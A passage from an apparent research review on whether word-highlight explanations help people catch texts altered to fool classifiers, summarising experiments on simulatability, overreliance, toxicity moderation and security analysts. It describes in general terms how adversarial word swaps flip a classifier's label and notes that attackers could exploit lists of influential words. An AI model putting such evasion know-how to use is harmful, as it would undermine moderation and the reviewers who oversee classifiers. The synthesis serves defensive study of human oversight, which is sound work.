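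Nguyen also mixed wrong words into the highlights, which matters because displays for altered texts would contain many false highlights. People were right 86% of the time when shown the ten words from a film review with the highest gradient scores. Replacing two of the ten with random words lowered this to 80%, and replacing eight lowered it to 65%, so a few good words among many bad ones still helped. But random words are probably easier to ignore than the false highlights on an altered text, which tend to fall on words like "slow" that did influence the label.

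In this kind of test, if the software highlights "hilarious" and "funniest", anyone can guess that the classifier labeled the review "positive" without having learned how it would label another review. A reviewer gains little from being able to guess the label, because the software can display it.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 answers from students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, the students saw 16 examples with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the labels for the same new inputs again. Any improvement should come from the explanations, since nothing else had changed.

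In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input, its true label and the classifier's label, and had to predict the label of an edited version. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the classifier was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half, so that guessing the true label was no use. (A later human test doesn't have this safeguard. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), the classifiers were right on 80% to 90% of the sampled texts, so people who merely labelled the texts well could do well.)

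On short excerpts from film reviews, students predicted the label correctly about 63% of the time before seeing explanations, and accuracy changed little afterwards for every method. LIME, the only method that consisted purely of word scores, added 1.0 percentage points on the reviews, compared with 11.3 on a table of facts about people's incomes. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on text runs from about −9 to +11 points, so a large gain is unlikely, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful one.

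The counterfactual test is fairly close to reviewing altered texts, because most of the edits were word swaps. In one example, the classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive and "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" as negative. LIME's explanation of the first sentence included all three words that changed but gave each a weight below 0.04, so nothing in it suggested that swapping them would reverse the label. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

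The explanation of the original text couldn't show the weights of words added later, just as the highlight in the restaurant example couldn't show the weight of the removed word. The students had the advantage of seeing both versions, which a reviewer doesn't. But they had to predict a label, and someone who is bad at that may still be good at noticing a suspicious word.

### Editing reviews to fool a classifier

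*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing whether word scores teach people what would fool a classifier. The two classifiers had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are about 60% accurate at this task, while the classifiers reached 88% and 90%. Participants therefore had few useful intuitions and had to learn from the explanations.

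The 173 crowd workers first guessed how the classifier had labelled a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label and, preferably, change the label. They weren't allowed to change the review's account of the stay, so they were in effect making altered texts by hand. They saw the new label and confidence a few seconds after each edit.

Each person worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews. The highlights appeared only during practice, after the initial guess, and moved as the person edited. During the test, people had to rely on what they remembered. There were about 25 people in each of seven groups, which differed in the classifier and in the help they got:

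- Two groups worked with a simple linear classifier, which adds up word weights. One group got no explanation and the other saw highlights based on the weights.
- Five groups worked with BERT. One got no explanation, and two saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients.
- The remaining two BERT groups saw highlights from a linear "student", a simple model trained to copy BERT's answers on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT 88% of the time. One of these groups also got a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each label.

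| Classifier and help during practice | Correct guesses of the label | Labels changed, practice | Labels changed, test | Drop in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
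| BERT, student's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation made people significantly better at guessing the label. This is a stronger negative result than the one on film reviews, because people could test their ideas on the classifier and made about seven edits per review. Even with the linear classifier, whose weights explain it completely, they guessed little better than chance.

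The editing results are more varied. With the linear classifier, highlights helped a great deal while people could see them. At test, the benefit shrank to 2.9 points of confidence, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0. Arora and colleagues call this gain significant, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence is only suggestive.

With BERT, neither LIME nor integrated gradients had a clear effect at test. Compared with no explanation, LIME changed the drop in confidence by −2.9 points (−8.6 to 2.8) and integrated gradients by +1.0 (−4.6 to 6.6). The student's highlights did somewhat better, at +5.0 (−0.7 to 10.7). Only the group that also had the word lists clearly improved. Their edits lowered BERT's confidence by an extra 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9) and changed the label of an extra 18.7% of reviews (10.8 to 26.6).

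People using LIME made about 67% of their first substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words, where random choice would give about 20%. But their edits didn't lower BERT's confidence as much as edits guided by integrated gradients or the student's weights. People apparently followed the highlights whichever method produced them, and how useful the highlights were depended on the method.

The practice results may be more relevant to reviewers than the test results, since reviewers would have the highlights on screen. During practice, integrated gradients raised the share of changed labels by 8.8 percentage points (0.6 to 16.9), while LIME made no difference. This is some evidence that good highlights can direct people to words that influence a transformer's predictions. But the participants were doing the attacker's job, starting from an unaltered review, choosing any word to change,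 and seeing the result at once. A reviewer gets the finished text and has to work out whether someone else has changed it, and where.

The word lists are the most interesting part of the experiment for reviewing attacks, because a list of the classifier's strongest words can include one that an attacker has removed from the text, which a highlight cannot show. A reviewer who knows that "excellent" is on the list might look more closely at an unusual synonym for it. This is a guess, because the participants used the lists only to make altered texts, not to find them. Attackers could also use the lists.

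The task was also unusual because people already have strong opinions about whether a film review is positive or a comment is abusive. These opinions may interfere with learning what a classifier does, or make it less necessary. The participants were crowd workers, not moderators. According to Sarpong and Commey, studies in which experts use attributions in their own work remain rare, although they are often the most useful for decisions.

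### How many words, and in which direction

In Nguyen's experiment, highlighting 20 words worked about as well as highlighting 10. Averaged over gradients, leave-one-out masking and the more thorough version of LIME, accuracy fell from 87% with 10 words to 85% with 20 on film reviews, and rose from 75% to 78% on newsgroup posts. One plausible reason for the difference is that a few words like "terrific" are enough to show a review's sentiment, while identifying a post's topic takes more words.

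In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) asked people which of two classifiers seemed more reasonable, based on the words highlighted for each. When the highlights were of similar quality, people tended to prefer the classifier with more of them. On Amazon product reviews, no explanation method helped people pick the better classifier significantly more often than random highlights did.

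Single words may also be too small a unit. In another of their tasks, people saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence from a text and guessed its category. A correct guess earned 1 point if the person was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong guess lost the same amount. On scientific abstracts, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to the words, scored 0.26 with single words and 0.44 with phrases of two to four words.

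Part of this gain must come from showing more text, because random phrases scored 0.29 and random words 0.07. LIME scored 0.70 with single words, so a good choice of words can make up for the lack of context. Phrases might also make alterations easier to notice, since "the US and porcelain" looks much odder than "porcelain" alone, but nobody seems to have tested this. The drawback of phrases is that each false highlight would cover more text.

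*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports a similar result, but with a language model in place of the human reader. The model had to predict how another model would answer changed versions of a question. Among explanations based on attribution scores, showing the highest-scoring sentence improved its predictions most, while showing the highest-scoring single word made almost no difference or made them worse.

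Such results are doubtful evidence about people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models can bypass the explanations in these tests, because if the prompt names the categories, the model can use what it already knows about the task to classify the text itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains a second model with the classifier's architecture to predict the classifier's answers from texts with explanations added, and treats the improvement as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people.

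Experiments with people give limited support for relying on automatic measures of explanation quality. Nguyen compared people's accuracy with how far the classifier's confidence fell when the top words were deleted. On film reviews, correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, depending on whether the classifier was right and which label it gave. For one group of newsgroup posts, the correlation was negative.

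The last choice is whether to show only the words that support the label or also those that count against it, usually in a second colour. Nguyen describes an email from the atheism newsgroup that the classifier assigned to Christianity because of words like "thank" and "discussions". Most people guessed "atheism", and Nguyen suggests that also showing "atheism" as evidence against the label would have helped them see what the classifier had done.

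For texts on which the classifier was unsure, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people three pieces of evidence for the label, three against it, and the classifier's confidence, then asked them to identify the true category. LIME's average score was close to zero on both datasets. On the Amazon reviews the classifier got wrong, it was −0.45, about the same as the −0.43 for random words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think LIME found convincing words for both sides and left people undecided.

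This result is discouraging for altered texts, which are misclassified by design and often lie near the boundary between two labels. But the participants, unlike reviewers, couldn't see the text itself. The experiment also had no group that saw only the supporting evidence, so it can't show whether adding the second direction helped or hurt.

The restaurant example gives one reason to show evidence against the label as well as evidence for it. In "First-class chips, slow service", the altered word, "first-class", counts weakly against the negative label. A display that shows only supporting evidence would leave it blank, while a display with two colours would tint it faintly. The reviewer might still miss the tint, since some participants in experiments by Schuff and colleagues mistook the faintest shades for no colour.

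## Experiments on trust and decisions when the classifier is wrong

By definition, the classifier has mislabeled an altered text, so highlights improve a reviewer's decision only if they make the reviewer more likely to reject the label. No published experiment seems to have had people review altered texts with and without highlighted words, but two have tested part of this. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people about altered texts without giving them explanations. Arora and colleagues gave people highlights, but had them alter the texts themselves.

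The best substitutes for direct evidence are experiments in which people saw a classifier's label, with or without an explanation, and had to decide whether it was right. Most used ordinary inputs that the classifier sometimes got wrong, and one used altered images. The participants were mainly volunteers and paid crowd workers, not professional reviewers. Highlights rarely helped them catch the classifier's errors and sometimes led them to accept more of them.

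### When more trust is an improvement

Trusting a classifier more leads to better decisions when its label is right and worse ones when its label is wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a reviewer either accepts the classifier's label or chooses the other one. Let $q$ be the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly, $a_r$ the share of its right labels that reviewers accept, and $a_w$ the share of its wrong labels that they accept. The share of correct decisions is

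$$A = q\,a_r + (1-q)(1-a_w).$$

If highlights raise both acceptance rates by the same amount $\delta$, then $A$ changes by $(2q-1)\delta$. When the classifier is right 87% of the time, a 10-point rise in acceptance raises accuracy by 7.4 points, although people have become no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The same rise doesn't change accuracy when the classifier is right half the time, and it lowers accuracy by 10 points on altered texts, where $q = 0$.

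Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a classifier with 87% accuracy to help people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each experimental group had 80 crowd workers, who each judged 20 reviews. Without help, they did little better than chance. Showing them the classifier's label raised their accuracy by about 21% in relative terms, and showing them both the label and the classifier's accuracy raised it by about 46%. Showing the label with highlights instead of the accuracy figure worked about as well. Highlights without the label helped only slightly.

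The highlights had much the same effect as telling participants that the classifier was good. It was good, so trusting it helped them. Participants accepted correct labels somewhat more often than wrong ones, so they weren't following the classifier blindly. But they gave little weight to its stated accuracy, and trusted the labels more even when that accuracy was low.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations raised people's accuracy. In all eight, the program alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. Lai and Tan's participants reached at most 74.6% accuracy, 12 points below the classifier. These results are a poor guide to how people would perform on altered texts, because the classifier alone is always wrong on those.

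In a realistic queue, reviewers' overall accuracy can also rise while they miss more attacks. In the earlier example, Sabir and colleagues' detector flagged 95 altered reviews and 792 clean ones. If the classifier labelled all the clean ones correctly, and highlights raise the rate at which reviewers accept labels by 10 percentage points for both groups, reviewers make about 79 more correct decisions on clean reviews and let 9 or 10 more altered ones through. Their accuracy on the queue rises by almost 8 points.

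Overreliance therefore needs its own measure. The simplest is $a_w$, the share of wrong labels that people accept, but it includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. A stricter measure requires people to answer once before they see the classifier's label and once after:

$$h = \frac{\text{right first answers that people drop for the classifier's wrong label}}{\text{all right first answers on texts that the classifier labels wrongly}}.$$

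The corresponding rate, $g$, is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after seeing a right label. Good highlights would lower $h$ without lowering $g$ much. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, count both kinds of switch, calling them "negative consultations" and "positive consultations".

### Right and wrong labels on ordinary texts

In their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues made the classifier about as accurate as the participants, so that participants would gain little by simply accepting its labels. About 100 crowd workers per group classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. A RoBERTa classifier suggested a label for each review and displayed its confidence; it was right on 42 of the 50. Some groups also saw highlights from LIME.

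On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the classifier's label and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. The highlights made no significant difference to overall accuracy on beer or book reviews. But on beer reviews they raised accuracy when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong. On book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews the classifier labelled wrongly.

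Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the classifier's mistakes on book reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after each review whether they had been right, which a moderator usually doesn't. The contrast could also come from the particular reviews used, since the classifier got only eight of each kind wrong.

The comparison with book reviews is more hopeful for altered texts. People can usually still tell the correct label of an altered text, and highlighting a harmless word such as "fries" might make the classifier's mistake more obvious.

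Bansal and colleagues had one of their team pick out the most persuasive phrase for each label by hand, but people were not significantly more accurate with these highlights than with LIME's. Colouring the evidence for both labels didn't significantly change accuracy either, although in a pilot experiment it had seemed to reduce the harm from wrong labels. The researchers also tried showing evidence for both labels only when the classifier's confidence was below its median of about 89%. People accepted fewer of the low-confidence labels, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the label and confidence alone.

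Such a display might do better on altered texts. Many of them are close to the boundary between two labels, where confidence is low, so the reviewer would see the evidence for both labels. The confidence figure alone would also be a warning, and it requires no extra computation. But an attacker who expects this can keep changing words until the confidence is high.

In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026), Yao directly measured how often people switched their answers. Seventy people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, then judged them again after seeing a second screen. For 20 of the items, that screen showed a classifier's label and score, sometimes with SHAP highlights. Yao chose the items so that the classifier was wrong on 10 of the 25. The switching rates in the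 table are calculated from the counts in the thesis.

| What the second screen showed | Wrong label: people ended up agreeing | Wrong label: people dropped a right answer ($h$) | Right label: people corrected a wrong answer ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score | 61% | 45% | 61% |
| Label, score and highlights | 61% | 46% | 59% |
| The same, highlights revealed three at a time | 59% | 36% | 71% |
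| The same, with a warning about the model's limits | 52% | 38% | 51% |

Adding ordinary highlights made almost no difference to any of these rates. The odds of ending up with the wrong label were 1.04 times as high with highlights as without, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.50, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Final accuracy was 70.0% with highlights, 70.6% with only the label and score, and 73.4% when the second screen showed no label. Yet people's confidence in their answers rose by 8.1 points out of 100 with highlights, compared with 5.1 without them.

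The table offers only weak evidence that revealing the highlights gradually, strongest first, makes people less likely to adopt a wrong label. The odds of adopting one were 0.71 times those with ordinary highlights, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27, which includes no difference. People also spent about twice as long on the screen (a median of 7.8 seconds, compared with 4.0), so the extra time may have mattered more than the order of the words.

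The warning was that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. With the warning, people agreed less often with wrong labels, but they also agreed less often with right ones (88%, compared with 94% without it). These differences are also uncertain, but they resemble a result from Tonni and colleagues, in which raters who were warned about altered texts became more suspicious of the originals too.

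### When the classifier finds nothing wrong

Someone who disguises an abusive post wants the classifier to label it "harmless". *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) reports the experiment closest to this situation, although it didn't use altered texts.

The researchers showed 480 crowd workers 48 Wikipedia comments each and asked them to guess what share of people would call each comment toxic, with the options being under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or over three quarters. They chose many comments that the classifier got wrong, so that people couldn't do well just by trusting it. The classifier was right on only 37.5% of the comments when measured against fresh ratings from another group of workers. The instructions described it as "not entirely reliable".

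| What people saw | Correct guesses | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no label | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Label, no highlights | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the label made people agree with the classifier more often, whether it was right or wrong. Adding highlights did not change their accuracy or how often they agreed with it overall. The experiment was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Two other kinds of highlight, one limited to the most toxic passage and one based on a simple list of toxic words, did no better.

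Highlights changed the kinds of mistakes people made more than they changed accuracy. When people saw highlights without a label, they missed 35.3% of the toxic comments, compared with 27.6% when they saw only the comment, but they also called fewer harmless comments toxic. Both changes were statistically significant. When people already had the label, adding highlights shifted the errors in the same direction, but not significantly.

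The classifier used by Carton and colleagues highlighted text it classified as toxic, so a comment it labelled "harmless" usually had little or no highlighting. Highlights made people less likely to agree with a "toxic" label and more likely to agree with a "harmless" one. Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest. People could decide that a highlighted word was innocent, but they had no such word to question when a comment had no highlights.

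This is a bad sign for reviewing disguised abuse. If the classifier misses an altered insult, this kind of display leaves it unmarked, like an ordinary comment. LIME or SHAP would normally colour something in any text, but colour on commas and articles, as in Kamp and colleagues' experiment, may not make the reviewer more suspicious.

### Tests with altered inputs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran the missing comparison, but with pictures. Their 320 participants saw a photograph, a classifier's label and its confidence, and said whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the label, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. A third of the photographs in the pool had pixel changes too small to influence a person's judgment, and participants didn't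 know which ones.

One set of photographs showed all kinds of animals and objects, and the other showed only dogs. On altered photographs from the general set, heatmaps helped people at least as much as the confidence figure alone. Similar training pictures helped more than heatmaps, raising people's accuracy to 75.1%, about 4 points higher than with the confidence figure alone. On altered photographs of dogs, people did best with just the confidence figure. Those who also saw a heatmap or similar pictures tended to accept more of the wrong labels.

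| What people saw besides the label | General photographs, correct | Dog photographs, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and a heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The table covers unaltered and altered photographs together. GradCAM computes its heatmap from gradients, while extremal perturbation searches for the parts of the picture that produce the highest confidence in the label. The heatmap made without the classifier marked the most eye-catching object. People did about as well with it as with GradCAM, so knowing which parts of the picture the classifier had used seems to have helped them little.

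Most people recognise everyday objects but can't tell similar dog breeds apart. Participants could therefore check the labels themselves in the general set, but with dogs they had more reason to be swayed by whatever was shown with the label. If text works the same way, highlights are more dangerous when reviewers can't easily judge the text unaided, as with fake hotel reviews, than when they can, as with film reviews.

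Word highlights could work better on altered text than heatmaps did on altered pictures. The changes to the pictures were practically invisible and spread across the image, so a heatmap had no altered object to mark, whereas a swapped word is visible and sits in one place. The success of showing similar pictures also suggests a different display for text, in which the reviewer sees training texts with the label the classifier chose. A wrong label might then look out of place, since friendly restaurant reviews don't resemble complaints. None of these experiments tried this on altered text.

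*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* reports a more favourable result for heatmaps. Participants tried to predict a classifier's answers on unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. Heatmaps and examples both helped them catch errors, and heatmaps helped more. The researchers had previously found that people tend to assume a classifier decides as they do, and they tested whether explanations could break this habit. Breaking it could also help reviewers of adversarial text.

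Matschak and colleagues used tables of data instead. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and let them change their answers after seeing a classifier's prediction. About half of the participants also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The classifier was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers manipulated some of its inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, each participant changed one right answer to a wrong one and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones.

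People who found the system more transparent made more switches of both kinds. They also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar trust in the system and similar views of its responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations encourage scrutiny but also weaken it.

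The evidence that the explanations themselves caused harm is weaker than this suggests. The researchers assigned the SHAP scores at random, but not how transparent people found the system or how much they trusted it. The correlation between having SHAP scores and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which is indistinguishable from zero with 200 people. Explanations could plausibly cause overreliance in this way, but the experiment doesn't firmly establish that they did.

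### What people say they trust

Trust ratings are an unreliable substitute for decisions. *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019), another master's thesis, tested whether trust comes from a classifier's accuracy or from its explanations. The 327 participants acted as social media administrators looking for offensive tweets. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time and gave truthful explanations, nonsensical ones or none.

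The classifier's accuracy affected trust the most. Good explanations didn't make people trust the worst classifier, and there was no evidence that explanations increased reported trust in any classifier. With the 76% classifier, people reported less trust and less understanding when the explanations were nonsensical than when they were truthful. With the best and worst classifiers, the kind of explanation made no difference to trust.

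People weren't taken in by a bad classifier, which is reassuring, but an attacker doesn't have to make the whole classifier bad. A moderation classifier can be right on thousands of ordinary posts and still misclassify the few that someone has altered. If people base their trust mainly on its record, they will also trust it on the altered posts.

Papenmeier also measured how often people abandoned a correct judgment to follow the classifier. They did this less often with the 97% classifier without explanations than with the 3% classifier, although they said they trusted the former most. This may partly be because a classifier that makes so few errors gives people few chances to follow a wrong prediction. People were more willing to follow an accurate classifier when it came with meaningful explanations, even though they didn't report trusting it more.

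Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and results. On beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked highlights called the classifier's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its label and confidence, but the group with highlights wasn't significantly more accurate. Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the highlights. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), every participant saw the classifier's top five words, and giving feedback on its work affected how accurate and trustworthy people thought it was.

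When asked for their opinions, participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which tested explanations of fake-review detection, mostly complained that they couldn't see how the highlighted words related to the system's reasoning. They wanted fewer highlights, with notes on why each word mattered, and some suggested combining highlights with prose.

### Saving time and effort

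The best argument for highlights is that they make the work easier. In Carton and colleagues' experiment, adding the classifier's label slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. With both the label and highlights, people were 1.9 seconds faster than with the label alone. Over 1,000 comments, that would save about half an hour without any measurable loss of accuracy. But people who saw neither label nor highlights were almost as fast, so the saving matters mainly where the software has to show a label.

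Among Bansal and colleagues' participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27% of the beer group and 32% of the book group said that highlights helped them read faster, although the researchers didn't analyse reading times. In Yao's experiment, people took longer with highlights, spending a median of 4.0 seconds on the second screen, compared with 2.6 seconds when it showed only the label and score. They had already read the item by then, so the highlights gave them more to look at and couldn't save them any reading.

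Highlights should save the most effort when a few words are enough to check the label. If a classifier labels a comment abusive and an insult is highlighted, the reviewer can read the insult in context and decide. To check the label "harmless", the reviewer has to rule out abuse anywhere in the comment, which no highlighted word can do. Reading only the text around the highlights is therefore safer for labels that depend on something present in the text than for "harmless", which is the label that people who disguise abuse are trying to get.

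One possible safeguard is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the label and highlights. Bansal and colleagues suggest this to keep people from anchoring on the classifier's answer, but note that it may lose the gain in speed. It may also not be enough, because Yao's participants all gave a first answer and still dropped 46% of their correct ones when the classifier showed a wrong label with ordinary highlights.

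## Studies of security analysts and content moderators

Most participants in the experiments on trust were volunteers or crowd workers, who had one screen and little to lose from a mistake. A security analyst has other tools, has seen many false alarms, and may have to explain later why a threat got through. The same highlights could therefore be either more useful or less useful to professionals than to these participants.

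Security researchers have rarely tested explanations on users. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos et al., 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning for computer security and classified 75 of them in detail. More than half of the reviewed work aimed to help users make decisions, but only 14% of it tested explanations on users, and the median test had eight participants. A test that small can show that a display is confusing, but it can't reliably show whether the display makes decisions five points more accurate.

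Some studies of analysts and moderators have been larger, but none seems to have used altered texts, so each only partly matches the reviewer's situation.

### Explanations for people who know the field

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge as they worked with an AI system on blocking malicious domains. Attackers use these internet addresses for purposes such as phishing, where a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. The researchers compared separate groups to see what difference explanations of the system's decisions made.

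The explanations did not improve performance or build trust, though they didn't add to the workload that participants reported. Participants with domain knowledge reported lower trust after using them. Based on what participants told them, Roch and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people apply their own criteria and may doubt the system's decisions more when they see where it draws its boundaries. For example, an analyst who judges a domain mainly by its age may lose confidence on learning that the system used other criteria.

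If people had lost trust mainly in the system's wrong decisions, their performance should have risen. It didn't, so they probably either lost trust in its right and wrong decisions alike or lost too little trust to affect their performance.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. If the researchers split the participants evenly between two groups, they had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. The experiment also used domains rather than texts. Attackers create malicious domains, but Roch and colleagues don't mention any inputs altered to fool the system.

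A test with professional fraud analysts had a similar result, according to the researchers' account on the AI research news site AIhub. The analysts judged real online purchases for which the researchers already knew the right answer. Adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter (a method for models built from decision trees) to the model's prediction did not improve their decisions.

This study is in some ways the comparison that is missing for altered texts, since it used professional reviewers, standard scoring methods and a baseline that showed the prediction alone. However, the reviewers judged transactions rather than texts. Fraudsters also try to make purchases look normal, but a purchase contains nothing like a sentence that any reader can understand without help.

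Ordinary internet users seem to benefit more. In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025), 150 people got either standard phishing warnings or warnings that explained the signs of phishing. Those who got the explanations identified phishing more accurately, even without a warning, and the gains were largest among people who knew little about security. Explanations can teach novices what experts already know, which may be why the result differs from that of Roch and colleagues. The attacks were also meant to fool people rather than a classifier.

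### What analysts say they would accept

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) got more favourable answers in *Too Much to Trust?* by asking analysts for their views. The analysts worked in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems and sort incoming alerts. The researchers surveyed 248 analysts, showing them screenshots of two dashboards with features such as attribution scores, confidence figures and attack timelines. They also interviewed 24 analysts.

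Participants were consistently willing to accept a system's output, even if it was less accurate, when the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. One interviewee argued that extra information that was 60% accurate could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience when not to rely on it.

These answers are consistent with the experiment on domain blocking. Survey respondents can imagine a relevant, well-supported explanation, while participants in an experiment have to judge the explanations they get. Survey respondents also face no penalty for trusting a wrong output. Rastogi and colleagues recruited partly by asking respondents to forward the invitation, which they acknowledge can bias a sample. Analysts interested in explainable AI may have been more likely to reply.

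Even if analysts behave as they say, it isn't clear that this would be good. Suppose one system is right on 95% of alerts without explanations, and another is right on 90% with them. Analysts who accept everything from the second system make 50 more mistakes per 1,000 alerts. To match the first system, they would have to use the explanations to catch half of the second system's 100 errors without rejecting any correct output. The laboratory findings on overreliance give little reason to expect that they would.

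In the interviews, analysts were less enthusiastic about attribution scores than survey respondents were about explanations in general. They rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature scores when sorting alerts in real time. They wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack and a recommended next step. One said detailed scores wouldn't be the first thing to look at, and another called the graphics merely "OK". Interest in the model's inner workings came mainly from the most senior analysts, who investigate complex attacks after the first alarm.

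Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line from a computer's log, about the closest their study comes to text. The line records a failed password for the invalid user "admin". LIME would highlight terms like "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". They think a more helpful explanation would add that the same address had tried to log in to other machines and that the attempts matched a known campaign. Neither fact appears in the line, so no method that scores the line's words could highlight it, just as none could highlight the missing "excellent" in the restaurant review.

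Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a system that adapts explanations to an analyst's role and the urgency of the alert. In a simulated pilot with 10 alerts, the average time per alert fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 minutes with CORTEX. But they don't say how many analysts took part or whether decisions became more accurate, and the pilot had no group without explanations. None of the participants judged real material from an attacker.

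### A trial in a live security team

Analysts may not look at an explanation at all. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes adding SHAP scores to the software used by a working team of 11 analysts. The team checked PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) that automated systems had flagged as possible malware. The new display ranked the ten features that most influenced the classifier, with red bars for signs of malware and green bars for signs of a harmless file.

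The researchers recorded the team's activity for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts in total, and analysts promoted 17 of them for further investigation. They opened an older explanation display for two of the nine cases promoted before the change and the new display for two of the eight promoted after it. Only one analyst answered the researchers' survey about trust and satisfaction.

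Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the new tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions, but their data could hardly have shown an improvement. In the 16 promoted cases where the classifier gave a definite verdict, analysts agreed with it 15 times, and the remaining case was still under investigation. The average time for cases with an opened explanation rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but each average covers only two cases, and one case in the second average stayed open for almost a day. The trial compared two explanation tools, so it provides no evidence about working without one.

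The finding that analysts rarely opened the explanations is more useful, because the reasons are fairly clear. The explanations were in a collapsible menu in a separate program from the main system where analysts recorded their conclusions. Some analysts had missed the training day. More fundamentally, the classifier was one of several detection tools that often contradicted each other, and working out why one had raised an alarm wasn't necessarily the fastest way to reach a decision. Analysts could also examine the suspicious file itself.

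Word highlights have an advantage here because they can appear directly on the text that a reviewer has to read anyway. But the last reason still applies, since a moderator can often judge a short post faster by reading it than by working out how the classifier processed it.

The trial used files instead of texts, but its conditions were closer to real attacks than those of most studies. Automated tools had already handled the easy cases, and malware authors try to avoid detection. However, the researchers couldn't tell which files, if any, had been changed to fool this particular classifier.

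The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the explanations than the analysts were. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of them, and all three wanted to see the classifier's confidence score. Another suggestion from the interviews was to show the total evidence on each side, because the top ten features account for only a small part of the prediction. Both additions could also help a reviewer notice that an altered text is close to the boundary between two labels.

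### Comparing styles of explanation

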